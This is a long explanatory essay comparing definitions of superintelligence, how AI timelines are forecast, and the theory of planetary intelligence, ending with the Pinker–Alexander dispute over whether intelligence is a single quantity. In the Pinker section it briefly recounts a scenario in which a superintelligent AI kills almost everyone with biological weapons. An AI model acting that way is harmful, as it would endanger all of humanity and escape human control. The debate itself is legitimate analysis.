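# Superintelligence and planetary intelligence: what the terms mean and whether it is sound to call them distant

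## What superintelligence means, and what it means to call it distant

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of intelligence that far exceeds human intelligence across nearly all cognitive work. Most people who use the word have a machine in mind, and they disagree widely about when such a machine might arrive. In September 2026 CBS News, in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, collected several answers. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, thought that superintelligence could emerge within one to ten years. Darrell West, who studies technology at the Brookings Institution, said that AI would need years, if not decades, to match human skills comprehensively. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said that today's systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. Other critics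 reject the idea outright, on the ground that intelligence is no single quantity of which a machine could have more. (Planetary intelligence, meaning knowledge that a planet-wide system acquires and acts on, is a separate idea, though people call it distant too.)

These answers address slightly different questions. AI Futures gave a date for superintelligence, while West gave one for human-level skill, which is a lower bar. Somebody who expects human-level skill in eight years and superintelligence in ten could agree with both. Mitchell gave no date. She described a gap in ability, which can be converted into a number of years only by assuming a speed of progress. So it helps to establish which milestone each date refers to before asking whose date is right.

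### Human level, and the step beyond it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for the human-level milestone, an AI system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work a capable human can do. Definitions of the term have varied. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites a 1997 definition from writing on international security, which described systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can stand in for human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, came up with the same phrase independently in 2001 and suggested it to Ben Goertzel as a book title, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could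 meet one of these definitions but not another. It might handle nearly all office work, for example, and still fall short of the charter's definition, since a good deal of valuable work is manual.

The idea of intelligence well beyond human level is older than the term AGI. The statistician Irving John Good (1965) called it ultraintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (reproduced by organism.earth in *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

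Good inferred from this that, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any human designer. It could design a machine better than itself, which could do the same again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now speak of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and those systems then do that research better. The term also covers weaker loops than Good's, including ones in which humans still do much of the work.

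Good's claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow seems too strong. His premise is that each machine is a better designer than the one before, which leaves open how much harder the next design problem is. If the problems get harder faster than the designers get better, the machines keep improving, but by less each time. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *From AGI to ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), treat this as a question of which grows faster. At one extreme they consider hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises as the quantity grows, so that on paper the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Real systems normally run into friction long before that, and their growth levels off in an S-shaped curve. They write that nobody knows where this friction begins for automated AI research.

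Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the timing, but that does not count against his definition, which most later writers have adjusted rather than replaced.

### Bostrom's definition and its three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known modern definition in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a set of online notes on the book, quotes him as defining a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains". This is looser than Good's definition in two ways. "Virtually all" allows for a few exceptions, and "humans" could mean typical humans, the best humans or humans working together, a choice that matters a lot.

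*Superintelligence 5*, from the same series of notes, summarises the chapter in which Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would do a year of thinking in a little under nine hours, and the outside world would seem almost to stand still. Chemical reactions and clinical trials would still take as long as they do now. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on problems that split into parts, and adding members or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

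The notes illustrate the difference between speed and numbers with the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one person would, unless they find a clever way to divide the work. It is much less clear what ten times the *quality* would mean.

Bostrom connected these forms by distinguishing direct from indirect reach. The forms differ in what they can do straight away, but each could in time develop the technology to create the others, so their indirect reach is the same. Wilks (2019), in a lecture at Gresham College, found this an odd conclusion about a mind that is merely very fast. The doubt seems reasonable, because if some ideas lie beyond a human-type mind however long it works, speed alone won't reach them. On the other hand, humans with enough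 time have built writing, mathematics and computers, each of which extended what a human-type mind can handle. This matters for predicting dates, because if the first form to arrive doesn't soon lead to the others, each of the three needs its own prediction.

Bostrom had reasons for expecting digital minds to be capable of all this. The notes list electronic components ten million times faster than neurons, memory that engineers can enlarge, and software that they can edit and copy at will. These are reasons to think the limit on digital minds' abilities is high, but they provide little evidence about how long it would take to get near that limit.

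### A score instead of a threshold

Legg and his co-author Marcus Hutter had already tried to do without the human yardstick altogether. Their informal starting point, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

and each symbol stands for a piece of the informal one.

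- $\pi$ is the agent: any rule that takes everything observed so far and picks the next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. In one of the paper's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land and keeps the coins if the guess is right. An intelligent player who notices that the coins are biased changes the guess.
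- $E$ is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program can describe, with the condition that the total reward on offer never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
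- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight the environment gets in the sum. Every extra bit of description halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

For example, an environment that needs 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. An agent that performs perfectly in the simple environment and scores zero in the complex one gets 0.125 from the pair, while an agent that does the reverse gets about 0.001. This is roughly why Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has very low universal intelligence. It could only play chess, which is complex enough to carry a tiny weight.

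The definition is attractive because it applies to anything that takes in signals and acts, with no reference to people. It also has a known upper bound, a theoretical agent named AIXI that always picks the action with the greatest expected future reward. But nobody can compute the score, because finding the shortest program for an arbitrary environment runs into the halting problem, as *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out. Any actual test is therefore an approximation. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds two objections. The first is that simple environments dominate the score, as just illustrated. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance on those at or below 100 bits determines nearly the whole score. The second is that program length depends on the machine that runs the program. Legg and Hutter reply that switching machines changes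 the length by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for any reasonable machine. That is fair for measuring complexity, but here an environment's weight depends exponentially on program length, so a difference of 20 bits can change the weight by a factor of about a million.

The formula gives a scale but doesn't specify the score at which superintelligence begins, so nobody can use it on its own to say that superintelligence has arrived or is ten years away.

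It also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, as any sum does. Przemyslaw Chojecki's *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) instead combines ten capability scores with a weighted geometric mean. Nine perfect scores and one zero have an ordinary average of 0.9, but their geometric mean is zero. Current AI systems are very uneven in their abilities, so two people can look at the same test results and disagree about how far along AI is because they combine the scores differently.

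### Definitions with a human yardstick

More recent definitions again compare machines with people, and try to be more exact about which people. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a set of levels that classify AI systems by how well they perform and how general they are. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, an "emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human, while "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, respectively. A system at the top level, "superhuman", outperforms 100% of humans, and Morris and colleagues call a general system at that level artificial superintelligence. Unlike Good's definition, theirs requires no margin, so a general system that is only slightly better than the best human in every field qualifies.

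According to METR, the framework placed ChatGPT and Gemini at the "emerging" level, which describes the models of that period and is now of historical interest. The framework was also weak because its percentiles required tests, and nobody had a good set of tests for general cognitive ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the 2026 follow-up, responds to this lack of empirical grounding with a cognitive framework for measuring progress.

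The wording most likely to come up in political debate is from a petition, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and says that many leading AI companies aim to build them within the coming decade. "Significantly" means that narrowly outperforming humans would not be enough. "All humans" could mean each human individually or all of them working together. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, told CBS News that a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people together "would certainly count", which leaves open whether something weaker would count too.

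Genewein and colleagues deliberately choose a demanding definition of superintelligence (ASI). They use AGI for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and ASI for one that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, doesn't qualify because it works in only one domain.

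At a minimum, they say, the system should reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it should do so at least about ten times faster. With 20,000 experts, the system would have about a year to beat 200,000 expert-years of work.

The 2010 cut-off on tools keeps the human yardstick fixed. Without it, the yardstick would move as better tools made people more capable, and a large enough group could match a superintelligence on any task by first building one and then asking it. The study also considers a higher bar, at which adding a large group of humans to the system would no longer improve its performance. It does not adopt this bar, partly because people can amplify their own abilities with AI, perhaps far into the superintelligent range, which would push the bar up further.

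### One system, several verdicts

Suppose a laboratory builds a system that clearly outperforms every individual expert in every cognitive field, from chemistry to tax law. But when the system and a well-run research institute with several thousand staff each spend ten years on a hard problem, the institute does better. Copies of the system might coordinate badly and repeat one another's mistakes, or running enough of them might cost too much. Is the system superintelligent?

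| Definition | Whom the system has to beat | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | The cleverest individual, by far, at everything intellectual | Yes, if "clear" counts as "far" |
| Bostrom, 2014 | "Humans", greatly, in virtually all domains | Yes against individuals, no if institutes count |
| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | Nobody; the formula gives a score | No verdict |
| Morris and colleagues, top level | Every human, by any margin | Yes |
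| Future of Life Institute | All humans, significantly, on essentially all cognitive tasks | Yes taken singly, no if pooled |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | No |

The system easily counts as AGI if AGI means being able to do the range of cognitive work a capable human can. On DeepMind's terms, it falls between AGI and ASI. The 2026 study acknowledges that a system in that range, performing at expert level but no higher across a broad set of tasks, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, though one below the study's own threshold. The answer also differs among Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. The system might qualify as a quality superintelligence, but it can't be a collective one, because a collective superintelligence must far outperform any existing thinking system, including research institutes.

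One might object that very little time would separate the "yes" and "no" rows of the table. Software can be copied perfectly, memories included, and Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances running in parallel. A laboratory with one machine better than any expert could run ten thousand copies of it and have its own institute within a week.

How much time depends on whether many minds add up to a much greater one, and the human record on this is unclear. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so total significant output hardly changed. He blamed poor organisation. Others replied that the easy discoveries had been made first, and one physicist said each of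 his experiments had to be far more complicated than the last. The estimate comes from unpublished counts and shouldn't carry much weight. Machines could overcome the organisational problem through better coordination among copies, but harder discoveries would slow them down however well they cooperated.

### What a date leaves out

Suppose everybody has agreed on a definition. A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, which people in the field call a timeline, is properly a spread of probability over years. Most public discussion reduces that spread to one number, usually the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. A hypothetical forecaster might have the following beliefs.

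| Years from now | Chance of arrival in this period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 15% | 15% |
| 5 to 10 | 10% | 25% |
| 10 to 25 | 25% | 50% |
| 25 to 50 | 20% | 70% |
| 50 to 100 | 12% | 82% |
| Later, or never | 18% | |

The median is 25 years, so a newspaper could accurately report that this forecaster thinks superintelligence is 25 years away. That is consistent with the same forecaster giving it a 15% chance of arriving within five years, slightly less than the chance of rolling a six with one die. The forecast has no average date because it includes some probability that superintelligence never arrives.

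The 15% requires hardly any special belief about the next few years. If arrival is equally likely in every year, given that it hasn't happened yet, a median of 25 years implies a yearly chance of about 2.7%. The chance of arrival within five years is then 1 − 0.5^(5/25), or about 13%. To combine a 25-year median with a negligible chance of early arrival, a forecaster has to know something fairly specific, for instance that a particular obstacle will take at least fifteen years to clear. A bell curve centred on year 25 with a standard deviation of five years puts the five-year chance at about one in 30,000, which is a confident forecast for a poorly understood process.

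Medians can even rank forecasters in the wrong order. Suppose another forecaster thinks superintelligence needs a new kind of hardware that is about a decade from production, and so has a median of 12 years but only a 3% chance within five. People would usually say this forecaster has much "shorter timelines" than the one in the table. But anyone worried about the next five years should find the forecast in the table more alarming, because it gives superintelligence a higher chance of arriving in that period.

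Genewein and colleagues point out, about their own subject, that when growth is exponential or faster, small uncertainties about its rate become enormous uncertainties about the outcome, and the mean or median forecast may give a decision-maker rather little information. A range such as the one to ten years that CBS News took from the AI Futures Project is more informative than a single year. But its meaning depends heavily on whether it is supposed to hold half of the probability or nearly all of it, and the news story doesn't give that figure.

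Two researchers can agree on all the facts and forecasts and still give different dates for superintelligence. Suppose both expect the system in the worked example to appear around 2032, and neither expects any system to beat tens of thousands of coordinated experts until about 2050. The one who uses Morris and colleagues' definition will say superintelligence is six years away, while the one who uses the definition in DeepMind's later study will say it is more than twenty years away. Even if they use the same definition and the same table of probabilities, they can seem to disagree if one quotes the 15% and the other quotes the median.

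## What planetary intelligence means

Planetary intelligence is the gathering and use of knowledge by a planet-wide system. The idea belongs mainly to astrobiology, the study of life in the universe, and people who use it usually want to understand how an industrialized planet can stay habitable. They don't measure planetary intelligence against human ability, so the thresholds for superintelligence don't help determine whether a planet has it.

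### Earlier ideas of a thinking planet

The geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky introduced the concept of the biosphere in 1926. He later wrote of a "noosphere" (from the Greek for mind), the layer of influence that collective thought has on the planet. This influence was small until humans developed science and industry. Gardels writes in *AI Is The Key To Planetary Self-Awareness* that the palaeontologist and theologian Pierre Teilhard de Chardin used the same word for a shared realm of reason that worldwide communication would create. In the 1970s, James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis developed the Gaia hypothesis, according to which living things keep Earth habitable through feedback with the air, oceans and rocks. The "global brain" is a looser metaphor in which networked people and computers work like the nerve cells of one planet-sized brain.

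Recent work on planetary intelligence draws most heavily on the Gaia hypothesis. In a typical Gaian feedback, a warmer climate makes rock weather faster, which removes more carbon dioxide from the air. Plants and soil microbes speed up this weathering. As carbon dioxide falls, the planet cools and the weathering slows again. No organism has to know or intend any of this. Scientists still disagree about whether such feedbacks are strong enough to keep conditions stable across the whole planet.

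### Five requirements

Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022) give the idea its fullest statement in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*. They define planetary intelligence as "the acquisition and application of collective knowledge, operating at a planetary scale". They add that this knowledge must be part of the workings of the planet's coupled systems, which include its air, water, ice, rock, living things and technology. If a worldwide network of thermometers recorded rising temperatures and nobody acted on the readings, the definition would not be met, because people would have acquired knowledge at a planetary scale without applying it.

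The three authors propose five properties that such a planet should have.

Emergence means that the whole has properties that nobody could predict from the parts alone. In *Planetary Intelligence*, an essay for general readers, Walker gives the example of ants choosing a nest. No ant can visit every site, but the colony compares them by pooling the experience of many ants that have each seen a few. An emergent whole often also changes what its parts do, as a society's customs affect its members' decisions.

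The planet's processes also have to form networks through which information flows. Evaporation and weathering connect the air, water and rock. Microbes and leaves add a second layer of connections, and farms, factories and power stations add a third. The layers connect where they act on the same thing, such as carbon dioxide in the air.

The information in these networks has to be semantic, meaning that it matters to the system that uses it. Claude Shannon's theory of communication measures how much information a channel carries, regardless of what the information is about. Anyone could calculate the slope of a sugar gradient in water, but the slope is meaningful only if something like a bacterium senses it and swims up it. Frank and colleagues extend this to oxygen. A lifeless planet might have as much oxygen in its air as a living one, but a change in the amount wouldn't be a signal to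 anything there. On Earth, living things respond to the change, and their response alters the amount of oxygen.

A planetary intelligence should also be a complex adaptive system. In such a system, partly independent agents interact to produce overall patterns that then influence the agents, much as buyers and sellers set prices and then react to them. Frank and colleagues emphasise boundaries that respond to signals, letting some things through and keeping others out. They speculate that the ozone layer is such a boundary. It exists because organisms add oxygen to the air, and it filters sunlight somewhat as a membrane filters what enters a cell.

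The last property is autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell's chemistry builds its membrane, the membrane holds the chemistry together, and the cell dies if either fails. A planet has this property if its processes keep re-creating the conditions they depend on.

### Why Earth counts as immature

Frank and colleagues sort inhabited planets into four stages. Two of these involve a technosphere, which is all of a civilisation's technology, viewed as a layer of the planet. The physicist Peter Haff, who proposed the term, counted bureaucracies as part of it, along with transport and communication systems.

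| Stage | Example | Feedback on the planet |
|---|---|---|
| Immature biosphere | Earth until about 2.5 billion years ago | Life has too little effect to shape the planet strongly |
| Mature biosphere | Earth after microbes filled the air with oxygen | Life has strong effects, which may help keep conditions stable |
| Immature technosphere | Earth today | Technology has strong effects that nobody planned |
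| Mature technosphere | None known | People deliberately keep technology's effects within the planet's limits |

Industrial civilisation already has most of the five properties. It is an emergent, adaptive system, and meaningful information flows through its many networks. However, it appears to lack self-maintenance. People have altered more than half of Earth's land surface, and they move about 8 million tonnes of phosphorus a year, compared with a natural flow of 1.1 million. Civilisation needs a fairly stable climate and working ecosystems, so it undermines itself by disturbing them. Turner (2025), in *Differentiating the Concepts of Biosphere, Technosphere, and Technobiosphere*, likewise contrasts the biosphere, which helps to maintain the climate and the major chemical cycles, with the technosphere, which disrupts them.

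Frank and colleagues' diagram of the stages ranks an immature technosphere below a mature biosphere in planetary intelligence, so by their account, oddly, Earth has become less intelligent since people invented the steam engine. The diagram is a sketch and isn't based on measurements.

They do have a simple mathematical model of the instability. A ratio, γ, compares the time over which a civilisation's population grows with the time over which the climate responds naturally. If γ is above 1, the civilisation changes the climate faster than natural processes such as weathering can compensate. As the population grows, the temperature rises past what the civilisation can tolerate, and deaths then exceed births. In one run, which starts from an Earth-like planet in the conditions of 1850, the climate crisis begins around the year 2800 and the population halves within three centuries. The real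 Earth is already warming noticeably, so the run is a useful illustration of overshoot but not a forecast.

The response to ozone loss is the paper's best example of planetary feedback that worked. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. In 1985 researchers reported severe seasonal thinning of the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to restrict the gases, and later tightened the limits. Manufacturers switched to substitutes, and the ozone layer has begun to recover.

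Satellites, ocean sensors and climate models have tracked global warming for decades, and governments have signed treaties about it, yet the concentration of carbon dioxide is still rising. Walker blames a mismatch of scale, since the governments and companies that make the rules are much smaller and shorter-lived than the climate they are trying to regulate. This can't be the full explanation, because the same kinds of institution dealt with ozone depletion. A few manufacturers made CFCs and could switch to other products, whereas nearly every part of the economy uses fossil fuels.

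Frank and colleagues call even the ozone response "nascent" because, they say, individuals and governments made the decisions locally. They want planetary intelligence to be more than the sum of such local activities. But an ant colony's choice of nest also consists entirely of what individual ants do, and Frank and colleagues offer no clear test for when a sum of local decisions amounts to more. Without one, it is hard to know what the ozone response would have needed to count fully as planetary intelligence.

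### Bratton's planetary sapience

The philosopher of technology Benjamin Bratton starts from computers in his 2021 essay *Planetary Sapience*. He asks the reader to imagine a film of Earth's 4.5-billion-year history. In its last moments, satellites surround the planet and cables wrap its land and seas. Bratton calls this layer planetary-scale computation and regards it as a sensory and cognitive organ that Earth has recently evolved, which the planet can use to work out how old it is and whether it is getting warmer.

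Bratton's main example is climate change. Nobody can feel a global average temperature, so researchers must combine records from all over the world and use simulations to work out what the temperature would have been without human activity. To Bratton, such computation, like the microscope, matters mainly for what it reveals. He thinks people should now use it to reshape Earth deliberately, having already done so by accident. This would mean redirecting computers from their main commercial purpose, which he says is predicting what individuals will do next, towards the long-term health of the planet.

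Bratton's idea differs from Gaia because Gaian feedback works without a model of anything. Rock weathers faster in a warm climate whether or not anybody has predicted the warming. A planet with sapience contains a model of itself, including possible futures that its inhabitants might still avoid. The idea also differs from the noosphere, at least if the noosphere means a single global mind. In a later essay for the journal *Antikythera*, Bratton rejects that picture and describes many kinds of intelligence at many scales, some ancient and some very new, in living things and machines. He writes there that planetary systems have evolved the capacity to monitor and model themselves and "hopefully deliberately self-correct".

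The "hopefully" marks Bratton's main difference from Frank and colleagues, who make self-maintenance a requirement. His account is largely about self-knowledge. Today's Earth does rather well on self-knowledge but badly on self-maintenance, so it can look impressive in his essay and immature in their paper. Bratton agrees that self-maintenance is missing. He writes that planetary intelligence must change course or risk extinction, because its own rise has done much to endanger it.

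Storey (2025), in *Encountering the Biomachinic Planet*, objects that once people see a planet as computable, they start to see it as controllable too. Records come from overlapping systems that fit together poorly, and a data set uniform enough to cover the globe leaves out local differences. Computation also uses energy and minerals, so it adds to the damage it measures. These objections count against moving from modelling a planet to managing it, since somebody who intervenes in a particular forest or river may need the local detail that a global model omits. They don't show that climate models are wrong about warming.

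### Objections to calling it intelligence

Some critics think the word "intelligence" doesn't apply. Frank and colleagues introduce collective intelligence with examples such as slime mould finding its way through a maze. The blogger wmbriggs replies in *Emergence Cannot Explain Intelligence* that the mould only follows an algorithm. Taken strictly, that standard would also rule out every computer program, including superintelligent ones.

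A more sympathetic critic, writing in Gaian Systems' *CCI 1.2. The Problem with Intelligence*, would keep the theory but rename it "planetary cognition". Cognition here means registering one's surroundings, while intelligence also involves understanding, forethought and choice. Frank and colleagues use the two words more or less interchangeably, and the definition of cognition they rely on (acquiring, processing, storing and acting on information) is broad enough to include bacteria. Big Think's *What do you think of when you hear the term “planetary intelligence”?* reports Walker's defence that the biosphere already has a kind of intelligence because it processes information on a planetary scale. But many things process information without being intelligent in the ordinary sense. The critic's term seems better for a planet of microbes, though "intelligence" fits well enough for a mature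 technosphere, where people foresee a danger and choose to avoid it.

A respondent to the paper, writing in the journal Inference, asks whether jungles are more intelligent than savannahs, deserts more intelligent than tundra, or an atmosphere with oxygen smarter than one without. The respondent argues that living things survive in so many different ways that putting them all on a single scale discards most of what matters. Frank and colleagues partly answer this with their five properties, which give each planet a profile instead of a score. However, they still speak of higher and lower degrees of planetary intelligence, and they don't explain how to compare planets that are strong in different properties.

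Another concern is that the concept implicitly assumes purpose. Critics had long ago raised the same objection to the Gaia hypothesis. Richard Dawkins and others thought it brought purpose into evolution, and some biologists saw no way for natural selection to produce a self-regulating planet. Frank and colleagues respond by citing later work on mechanisms that might select for stabilising feedback. They explicitly include purpose in their account of the technosphere, since a mature technosphere is one that people manage deliberately. They say the concept is partly aspirational, and they ask for whom a sustainable civilisation would be sustainable.

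The word "mature" is more questionable, because it suggests that a planet grows into this condition the way a child grows up. The respondent in *Inference* points out that organisms age and die after they mature, and that species disappear over tens of millions of years, so the comparison with growth gives no reason to expect a technosphere to last. The stages make more sense as a list of possibilities, because a civilisation that disturbs its planet may adjust or collapse, and the theory doesn't establish which is more likely.

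The same respondent asks where all the mature technospheres are. If they commonly arise and last for billions of years, it is odd that astronomers have found no sign of one. But this is strong evidence against them only if they would spread everywhere, as viruses do in the ocean. A bucket of seawater with no viruses in it would be good evidence that the ocean has none, while a bucket with no fish is weak evidence that the ocean has no fish. Frank and colleagues suggest that sustainable civilisations may use energy in subtler ways than astronomers once imagined, which is possible but makes their idea harder to test.

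The respondent concludes that planetary intelligence is a useful fiction, a story that might help humanity behave better. The authors' claims are not much stronger. They call their work "an exploration of an exploration", and the University of Rochester, where Frank works, announced it as a self-described thought experiment.

### How it differs from superintelligence

A system is superintelligent because of how well it performs, whereas Frank and colleagues call a planet intelligent when knowledge operates across the whole planet and helps it maintain itself. Walker doubts that artificial general intelligence should be the goal and argues instead for "artificial global intelligence", which she expects to look like a transition rather than a single invention.

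Superintelligence and planetary intelligence could each arrive without the other. Suppose a company builds a system that outperforms tens of thousands of coordinated experts, enough to meet even DeepMind's demanding definition of superintelligence. It runs in a few data centres, and customers pay it to design drugs and write software. Governments ignore its advice on the climate, and carbon dioxide keeps rising. Superintelligence then exists in a world whose technosphere is still immature.

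Suppose instead that AI never gets much better than it was in 2020. Over several decades, countries agree to tie their carbon taxes to the measured concentration of carbon dioxide, so that the taxes rise automatically whenever the concentration is above target. They do something similar for fertiliser and fishing. These rules survive wars and changes of government, and the climate stabilises. Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *The Ministry for the Future* (2020) imagines something like this, according to Storey, with instruments all over the world measuring industry's effects on the biosphere. The planet would then have a good claim to intelligence, even though no machine on it could think better than a competent chemist.

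Frank and colleagues would probably not count a benevolent superintelligence that took charge of the planet and stabilised it as planetary intelligence. They say that a benevolent dictator arguably wouldn't qualify, because the control would be local, and the same seems to apply to a single machine giving orders. The case would be different if the machine were one part of a system in which knowledge and decisions were spread across the world.

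"Distant" therefore means something different for each. For superintelligence, it usually means that many years remain before some system crosses a threshold of ability. A single laboratory could build that system, and testers could in principle check its ability within months. For planetary intelligence, much of what remains to be done is political. The ozone response needed a treaty as well as good chemistry, and governments already know enough about the climate to do far more than they have done. Better AI could help. Noema's *The Infrastructure Of Planetary Sapience* presents AI models that forecast weather and environmental change as early parts of such a system. But forecasts provide only the knowledge in the loop, which also requires action.

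The two also differ in whether they have to last to count as achieved. A machine that passed the tests for superintelligence would qualify even if its owners switched it off the next day. Planetary intelligence requires lasting self-maintenance, and Frank and colleagues expect the repair of the ozone layer and the climate to take decades to centuries. If governments brought carbon dioxide under control in 2040, people in 2041 could not yet know whether Earth had a mature technosphere or whether the improvement was temporary.

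## The view that no single superintelligent mind is coming

Anyone who gives a date for superintelligence assumes that a machine could be more intelligent than people in some general sense. Some critics doubt this because they see intelligence as a collection of abilities, not a single quantity that engineers can keep increasing until it passes the human level. The psychologist Steven Pinker concludes from this that extrapolating to superintelligence is a mistake. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) start from the same premise in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, but they think a great leap in intelligence has already begun, in the form of a society of people and machines.

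### Pinker's case against extrapolation

Pinker made his case during an argument about human extinction. In September 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's scenario "AI 2027", challenged him to a public debate. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) quotes at length one ending of that scenario, in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate but stood by his view that most such scenarios are "preposterous".

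In one argument quoted by Alexander, Pinker says the people who write these scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power, which they extrapolate from animals to dull humans to smart humans to a machine that knows everything. He regards an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and not others. He says any such system is "inherently limited by knowledge about the world attainable only by observation and experimentation".

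Pinker had made a similar complaint in 2022, in an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. According to New Savanna (2022), a blog whose author followed the exchange, Pinker asked for the specific mechanisms behind superintelligence and felt that Aaronson was offering him "superpowers". Robbins (2026) puts the same demand more briefly as "Smarter at what?" in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire on Pinker's dispute with Alexander.

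The demand for a mechanism is fair when somebody claims that a superintelligence would cure ageing or build a particular weapon, but it is a less fair test of whether machines will improve. Nobody could have explained in advance how larger language models would come to write working software, yet they learned to do it. Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his letter by IT之家.

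The point about observation is stronger. Suppose a new drug damages the liver of one patient in 5,000. Even a superintelligence could not be certain of discovering this by thought alone. Like human researchers, it would have to give the drug to about 15,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case.

But human experts work under the same limits, and the usual definitions of superintelligence require a machine only to outperform people, not to be omniscient. Genewein and colleagues, whose definition is among the most demanding, say that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent and might not be able to cure ageing or restore the climate. A machine that chose better experiments and learned more from each result would still be far ahead of a human laboratory, even if both had to wait for the same trials to finish. Some fields, such as mathematics, hardly need experiments. Genewein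 and colleagues' list of recent AI results includes a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, for the case in which an outside force acts on the fluid. So Pinker's limit is a good reason to expect slower progress in medicine than in mathematics, but it doesn't keep machines at or below the human level in either.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander answered soon afterwards with an open letter of his own. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that the process that produced the improvement will go on to produce GPT-7, 8 and 9. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good argument for putting the ceiling at today's level or just below the human level.

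He also cites evidence that mental abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor called *g*. Researchers have reported similar patterns in rats and primates. Alexander says the AI models that are best at translation are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in either. He says a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in models' scores on tests of subjects from grammar to software engineering.

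A figure like this usually comes from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. Statisticians search for the one weighted combination of columns that captures as much as possible of the difference between the rows. In the simplest case there are $n$ tests on a common scale, and every pair has the same correlation $r$. The combination then captures this share of the total variance:

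$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\,r}{n}$$

If the ten tests were unrelated, the share would be 10%. For it to reach 80%, every pair of tests would need a high correlation, about 0.78. We wouldn't expect scores to move together so closely if each ability were a separate mechanism that improved on its own schedule, so the figure counts against a strong version of Pinker's premise. Alexander overstates it slightly when he applies it to "any benchmark", because the share of total variance is an average across tests, and a single test can follow the common factor much less closely.

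But a common factor doesn't show that the models contain one general ability. In a group of children aged from 2 to 16, height, vocabulary and running speed will be strongly correlated, and one factor, age, will explain most of the differences between the children, even though height and vocabulary are different things. In a class of ten-year-olds, the correlation would be much weaker. AI models from GPT-2 to GPT-6 resemble the mixed-age group. Newer ones had more computing power and training data, which raised nearly all their scores at once. Among models released in the same month, the common factor might explain a good deal less, and more of the remaining differences would be of Pinker's kind, with each model better at some things and worse at others.

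Alexander can accept all of this. He suspects that the common cause is a model's size and the amount of its training data, much as the number of neurons may explain differences between animals. His forecast depends only on that cause continuing to operate, whatever it affects inside the machine.

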